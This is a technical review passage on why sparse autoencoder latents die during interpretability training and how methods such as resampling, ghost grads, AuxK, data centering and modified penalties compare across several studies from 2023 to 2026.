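Suppose an input has length 1 and its residual has length 0.3, at right angles to the reconstruction. If the shared bias is zero, a new latent made from this residual with an encoder vector of length 0.1 has a pre-activation of 0.03 on that input. If 64 latents with decoder vectors at right angles to each other contributed equally to the reconstruction, each would have an activation of about 0.12, so the new latent would not be selected. Real activations are unequal, so some new latents will be selected, but others may stay dead until the next reset. With an encoder vector of length 1, as in a dense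 version of the "Expander" rule, the pre-activation would be 0.3.

The two papers also differ in what they count as dead. The pseudocode in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* resets only latents that have not fired since the last check. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* resets any latent that fired on fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 samples, or less than about one in 51,000. Many of the rarer latents that Bricken and colleagues kept in A/1 would count as dead by that standard.

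Latents that the "Expander" rule resets at the same time all start from the same input. That works in an expander SAE, where each latent has its own set of coordinates, but the paper also uses the rule for its ordinary dense SAEs, where these latents become exact copies of each other. Only 0.6% of latents are dead in the dense SAE in its main comparison, but this figure would not include any copies that fire, since they count as alive.

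Copies may also affect one of the paper's control experiments, which divides the coordinates into separate blocks and assigns each latent to one of them. With 200 coordinates per latent, there are only two blocks, so latents reset together in the same block are again identical. The control SAE had 6.2% dead latents, compared with 0.7% in the matching expander SAE. The paper attributes the difference to the control's less varied sets of coordinates, but the reset rule may have contributed.

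These dead fractions are hard to compare with those for A/1. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, of which 64 fire on each token, so an average latent fires about 78 times in the 5,000-token test sample. A typical A/1 latent fires on at most one token in a thousand, so it would fire at most five times in a sample of that size. All the SAEs in the comparison use resampling, so the figures don't show how many latents would have died without it.

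The paper doesn't explain why it switches resampling off when more than 80% of latents are dead. In an SAE of this size, the limit prevents resampling from resetting more than 3,276 latents to the same input at once. But it also means resampling doesn't run when nearly all the latents are dead.

Other papers reset latents on similarly short schedules. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), which studies a model of medical records, checks every 500 steps for latents that have not fired for 1,000 steps. It resets them using the highest-loss inputs in the current batch. Because these windows overlap, a reset latent has only 500 steps to fire before it may be reset again. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which studies language models with some weights removed, resamples every 2,000 steps in a run of 20,000.

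These intervals are between a tenth and a fiftieth of Anthropic's, even though Bricken and colleagues warned that frequent resets make training diverge. In an SAE with only a ReLU, a thousand new latents can all add a small error at once. TopK SAEs may tolerate frequent resets better because at most $k$ latents can fire on an input.

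## Whether resampling is needed: rival methods and later evidence, 2024 to 2026

Three months after "Towards Monosemanticity", Anthropic reported that the share of latents that die increases with the size of the SAE, and that in very large SAEs it could easily exceed half even with resampling. The January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates* therefore proposed a replacement, ghost grads.

### Ghost grads

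Instead of overwriting weights at a few set points, ghost grads adds a term to the loss that gives dead latents a gradient at every step:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents (those that have not fired for 2 million tokens), replacing their ReLU with an exponential.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between this output and the residual.
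5. Rescale that error to match the normal reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

The gradient calculation treats both scale factors as constants. The exponential is positive and rising everywhere, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the scaled output of the dead latents and $s$ is the scale factor from step 3, then for dead latent $i$

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\lVert\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{g}\rVert_2^2=-2\,s\,e^{z_i}\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{g}).$$

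Training raises the pre-activation if $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{g})$ is positive. With a single dead latent, this requires a cosine similarity above 0.5 between its decoder vector and the residual. A random decoder vector has a much lower similarity, so the extra term lowers the pre-activation at first. But the term also turns the decoder vector toward the residual, and the pre-activation starts to rise once their cosine similarity passes 0.5.

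Anthropic found that ghost grads left very few dead latents, often none, and that the SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of alive latents. Ghost grads roughly double the compute for a given number of latents, but they can still save compute overall. If a fraction $\delta$ of $N$ latents dies under resampling, an SAE with ghost grads needs only $(1-\delta)N$ latents to have as many alive. Its compute is then proportional to $2(1-\delta)N$, which is less than $N$ if more than half the latents would have died.

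The advantage of ghost grads did not last. In February, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so ghost grads had applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Anthropic also wrote that ghost grads was a big improvement for one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. In March, Anthropic said that other changes, including bug fixes, had superseded several of its earlier improvements. The January and February issues now refer readers to the March issue for Anthropic's changed views on ghost grads.

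### DeepMind's comparison

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared the two methods directly. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (April 2024), a collection of short reports by Conmy, Nanda and several colleagues, includes one by Senthooran Rajamanoharan on ghost grads. That report plots L0 against loss recovered, the share of the language model's performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

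The original version of ghost grads kept latents alive and did better than training with neither method, but it typically recovered less loss than resampling at the same L0. Rajamanoharan identified step 3 as a likely cause, because it fixes the length of the dead latents' combined output. If only one latent is dead, it has to supply all of that output, so its gradient is orders of magnitude larger than if it were one of many. Multiplying the extra loss term by the fraction of dead latents (0.1 if 10% are dead) made ghost grads competitive with resampling.

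This may also explain why Anthropic's bug helped. Treating all latents as dead shrinks the gradient each one receives. In DeepMind's tests, the original version improved steadily as this initial phase grew from 0 to 100,000 steps, while the rescaled version did not improve.

The results were similar on models from the one-layer GELU-1L to Pythia-2.8B. On GELU-1L, resampling did comparatively better on neuron activations, where Bricken and colleagues had used it, and ghost grads did better on the layer's outputs. DeepMind saw no compelling reason to switch and kept resampling as its default. This is the most direct test of the two methods, though it measures reconstruction and not whether the extra latents are interpretable.

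The same update describes SAEs trained on toy models, where the true features are known. These SAEs usually recovered the features without resampling or ghost grads, but some needed resampling when there were many features relative to the number of dimensions.

### Preventing deaths

In April 2024, Anthropic published the training setup that had made both methods unnecessary in its own work. It considers the most important change to be in the L1 penalty. Decoder vectors no longer need to have length 1, and the penalty takes their length into account:

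$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2 .$$

Each latent's encoder vector also starts as a copy of its decoder vector. The penalty rises from zero to full strength over the first 5% of training.

The last two changes plausibly prevent deaths directly. The new setup starts every latent with parallel encoder and decoder vectors, which resampling gives a latent only after it has died. While the sparsity penalty is zero, the gradient lowers a latent's pre-activation only on inputs where firing makes the reconstruction worse.

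With this setup, less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, meaning that they had not fired in 10 million samples. In A/1, 4.1% were dead, even though a latent had to stay silent for ten times as many samples to count as dead. Anthropic saw no improvement in loss from resampling or ghost grads and dropped both. It left open whether resetting "low value" latents might help.

Anthropic did not test every change separately, and the setup differs from the 2023 one in other ways. The suggested learning rate is 0.00005, a twentieth of the 2023 value, and a lower rate may itself keep latents from dying. Anthropic also aimed to lower the loss, which is only a proxy for useful latents.

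### Very large SAEs

A month later, the same setup produced far more dead latents at a larger scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In the smallest SAE, 2% of the roughly 1 million latents were dead. In the largest, 65% of the roughly 34 million were dead, leaving about 12 million alive.

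Templeton and colleagues refer to the April 2024 update for their method, and the setup described there omits resampling. That setup did not prevent deaths at this size, since 65% of latents were dead. This result leaves open whether resampling would have revived them, though Anthropic's January report suggests that many would have died even with resampling.

Some of these latents may have been rare rather than dead. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE typically has a latent for a concept if the concept's frequency is at least about one over the number of alive latents. For the largest SAE, that is about one token in 12 million. A latent that fires this rarely has a 43% chance of staying silent for 10 million tokens, the window they used to identify dead latents. This probably explains only part of the 65% of latents counted as dead, but the problem grows with the size of the SAE.

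OpenAI had far fewer dead latents in an SAE about half as large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of the latents were dead. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term called AuxK.

AuxK resembles ghost grads but is simpler. On each input, it takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the residual $\mathbf{r}$. If their reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the full loss is

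$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{r}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}\rVert_2^2,$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. AuxK can reuse the pre-activations that the SAE has already computed, so it adds only about 10% to the compute, compared with roughly 100% for ghost grads.

| Language model | Latents | Measures against death | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | April 2024 setup | 2% |
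| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | April 2024 setup | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | April 2024 setup | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | AuxK and transposed start | 7% |
| GPT-2 small | 2 million | None | Up to 90% |

All five figures count latents that were silent for 10 million tokens, so the window does not explain the differences. But the 7% and the 90% come from different language models and SAE sizes. In the GPT-2 experiment, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to combining AuxK with the transposed start.

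Gao and colleagues also reported a result in favor of resampling. For comparison, they trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small and resampled the dead latents four times. These SAEs generally had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer. The TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations better at the same L0, but the two kinds of SAE differed in activation function as well as in the treatment of dead latents. Gao and colleagues did not combine TopK with resampling, so their results don't show that AuxK is better than resampling in the same SAE.

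Anthropic continued to move toward preventing dead latents. In January 2025, it described a setup with no resampling step that adds a small penalty whenever a latent does not fire, which gives silent latents a gradient. The setup also uses data to set each encoder bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training. In an SAE with 1 million latents, each would fire on about 1% of inputs, probably far less often than a newly resampled latent.

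Recent results support AuxK in most cases. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that almost no latents were dead with AuxK, while 61–83% were dead without it, depending on the layer. The paper's own change, which makes activations depend on the cosine similarity between the input and the encoder vector, reduced this to 28–72%.

AuxK is less effective in very sparse SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, dead latents became more common at an L0 of 15 despite AuxK, especially in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together. An AuxK variant designed for Matryoshka SAEs reduced the number of dead latents.

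Other researchers avoid both AuxK and resampling. *Aligned Training* (2026) restricts which weights an SAE can learn. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this reduced dead latents to near zero in SAEs with 4,096 latents, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs of that size.

### Dead latents as a sign of poor minima

Most of these methods come from trial and error. Since late 2025, several groups have tried to explain why latents die, and one explanation favors resampling.

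Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that SAE training can get stuck in what they call spurious partial minima. At such a point, changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss, as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. A better solution may exist elsewhere.

Their example has two features at right angles and two latents. The first latent fires on both features, and its decoder vector points halfway between them. It reconstructs both features as the same vector, with a squared error of 0.5 for each. The second is dead. If each latent represented a different feature, the error would be zero, but the dead latent gets no gradient that could move it toward either feature.

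Resampling under the 2023 rule would not break this deadlock, because the example allows only one latent to fire on each input. The rule would point the dead latent at one of the features and give it an encoder vector of length 0.28, a fifth of the first latent's. On that feature, its pre-activation would be 0.28 and the first latent's would be 1, so only the first would fire. In a plain ReLU SAE, both would fire, and the resampled latent would reduce the squared error on that feature from 0.5 to 0.3.

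Tang and colleagues tested resampling on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using SAEs with 131,072 latents. They trained for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each and compared standard training with resampling after step 5,000. Resampling led to a lower final loss.

This is evidence that resampling can help on a model much larger than the one in the original study. But the experiment did not test AuxK or report the fraction of dead latents, so it can't show that the loss fell because training escaped a partial minimum. The run was also short, at about 123 million tokens compared with 8 billion for A/1. Resampling may only have sped up training, so the gap could shrink in a longer run.

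### Activation outliers

In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Simon and colleagues found that many latents are dead before training begins. The same SAE setup left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They trace the difference to dimensions of the activation vector that have large values that barely change from one input to another.

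If the SAE does not subtract these constant values, a latent's pre-activation at the start of training has two parts:

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation vector. The first part is the same on every input. If it is very negative, the second part can never bring the pre-activation above zero.

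Simon and colleagues measure the size of the problem by $\gamma=\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert/\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. For random encoder vectors, the predicted share of latents with permanently negative pre-activations is $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 samples. The formula gives about 0.001% for $\gamma=1$ and 30% for $\gamma=8$, and it approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. TopK SAEs also lose latents that never rank among the top $k$. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with death from permanently negative pre-activations and 0.89 with death from never ranking in the top $k$.

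The remedy is to start the shared bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ at the center of the data. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of standard training. AuxK lowered this to about 25%, and centering lowered it to almost zero. AuxK can't revive latents whose pre-activations are always negative, because it also applies a ReLU to them.

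In 2023, Bricken and colleagues already initialized the shared bias at the geometric median, the remedy that Simon and colleagues recommend by default. The latents that resampling revived in "Towards Monosemanticity" therefore probably died for other reasons, such as the L1 penalty. Simon and colleagues do not analyze in detail the deaths that sparsity pressure causes during training.

Outliers are also unlikely to explain the dead latents in the 34-million-latent SAE, even though Anthropic's April 2024 setup no longer subtracts a bias from the input. Without that bias, a latent that starts with a negative pre-activation on every input cannot recover. But only 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, so at most about 2% of its latents can have started that way. All three SAEs used the same layer, so outliers should have left a similar share of latents dead in each.

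The experiments compare centering with standard training and AuxK, but not with resampling. Without centering, resampling would probably do badly on data with a large mean. At $\gamma=8$, two typical inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, because both consist mostly of the mean. New latents copied from raw inputs would therefore point in nearly the same direction and fire on almost every input.

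Centering does not always prevent dead latents. Simon and colleagues report in their paper that about 58% of latents in the genomic model Evo1 were still dead after training with centering, although their lay summary states that centering eliminated the problem in every model they tested. Just 4 of Evo1's 4,096 principal components contain 99% of the variance, so TopK rarely selects latents that point in other directions. Rescaling the data to equalize the variance across components solved this. Outliers seem to matter less for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every one they tried.

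### The geometry of the L1 penalty

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) attributes dead latents to the L1 objective. When many decoder vectors are similar, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the combination of latents that minimizes the loss. An SAE's encoder has only one layer and can't reproduce such large changes, so some latents end up never firing.

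Their alternative, AEN-SAE, adds a penalty on squared activations, which makes the best combination change more smoothly. It also gives each latent its own L1 weight based on its recent activity. They compared it with a TopK SAE on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 131,072 latents and about 400 million training tokens. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, where 1 is perfect.

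| Target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN-SAE | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN-SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

AEN-SAE had many more alive latents but reconstructed the activations much worse. On the smaller Pythia 70M, it had fewer dead latents than TopK at an L0 of about 32 (1.3% versus 13.9%), but more at an L0 of about 16 (6.6% versus 2.3%).

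These results give the theory only limited support. TopK has no L1 penalty, yet it had more dead latents at every sparsity level on Llama, so the L1 objective can't be the only cause. Chaudhry and colleagues say the activity-based weights penalize the most active latents more strongly, but their formula does the opposite and gives silent latents up to ten times the base penalty. The penalty on squared activations more plausibly explains why fewer latents died, because it penalizes several weak activations less than one strong one.

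Chaudhry and colleagues also used neither of the usual remedies, resampling and an auxiliary loss, on any model, so they compared AEN-SAE with a form of TopK that most practitioners would not use. They justify this partly by saying that resampling takes a lot of compute, but the 2023 procedure adds almost none. About 40% to 55% of their latents on Llama still died, and for future work they suggest combining their method with resampling that accounts for how similar the latents are and how much the SAE uses them.
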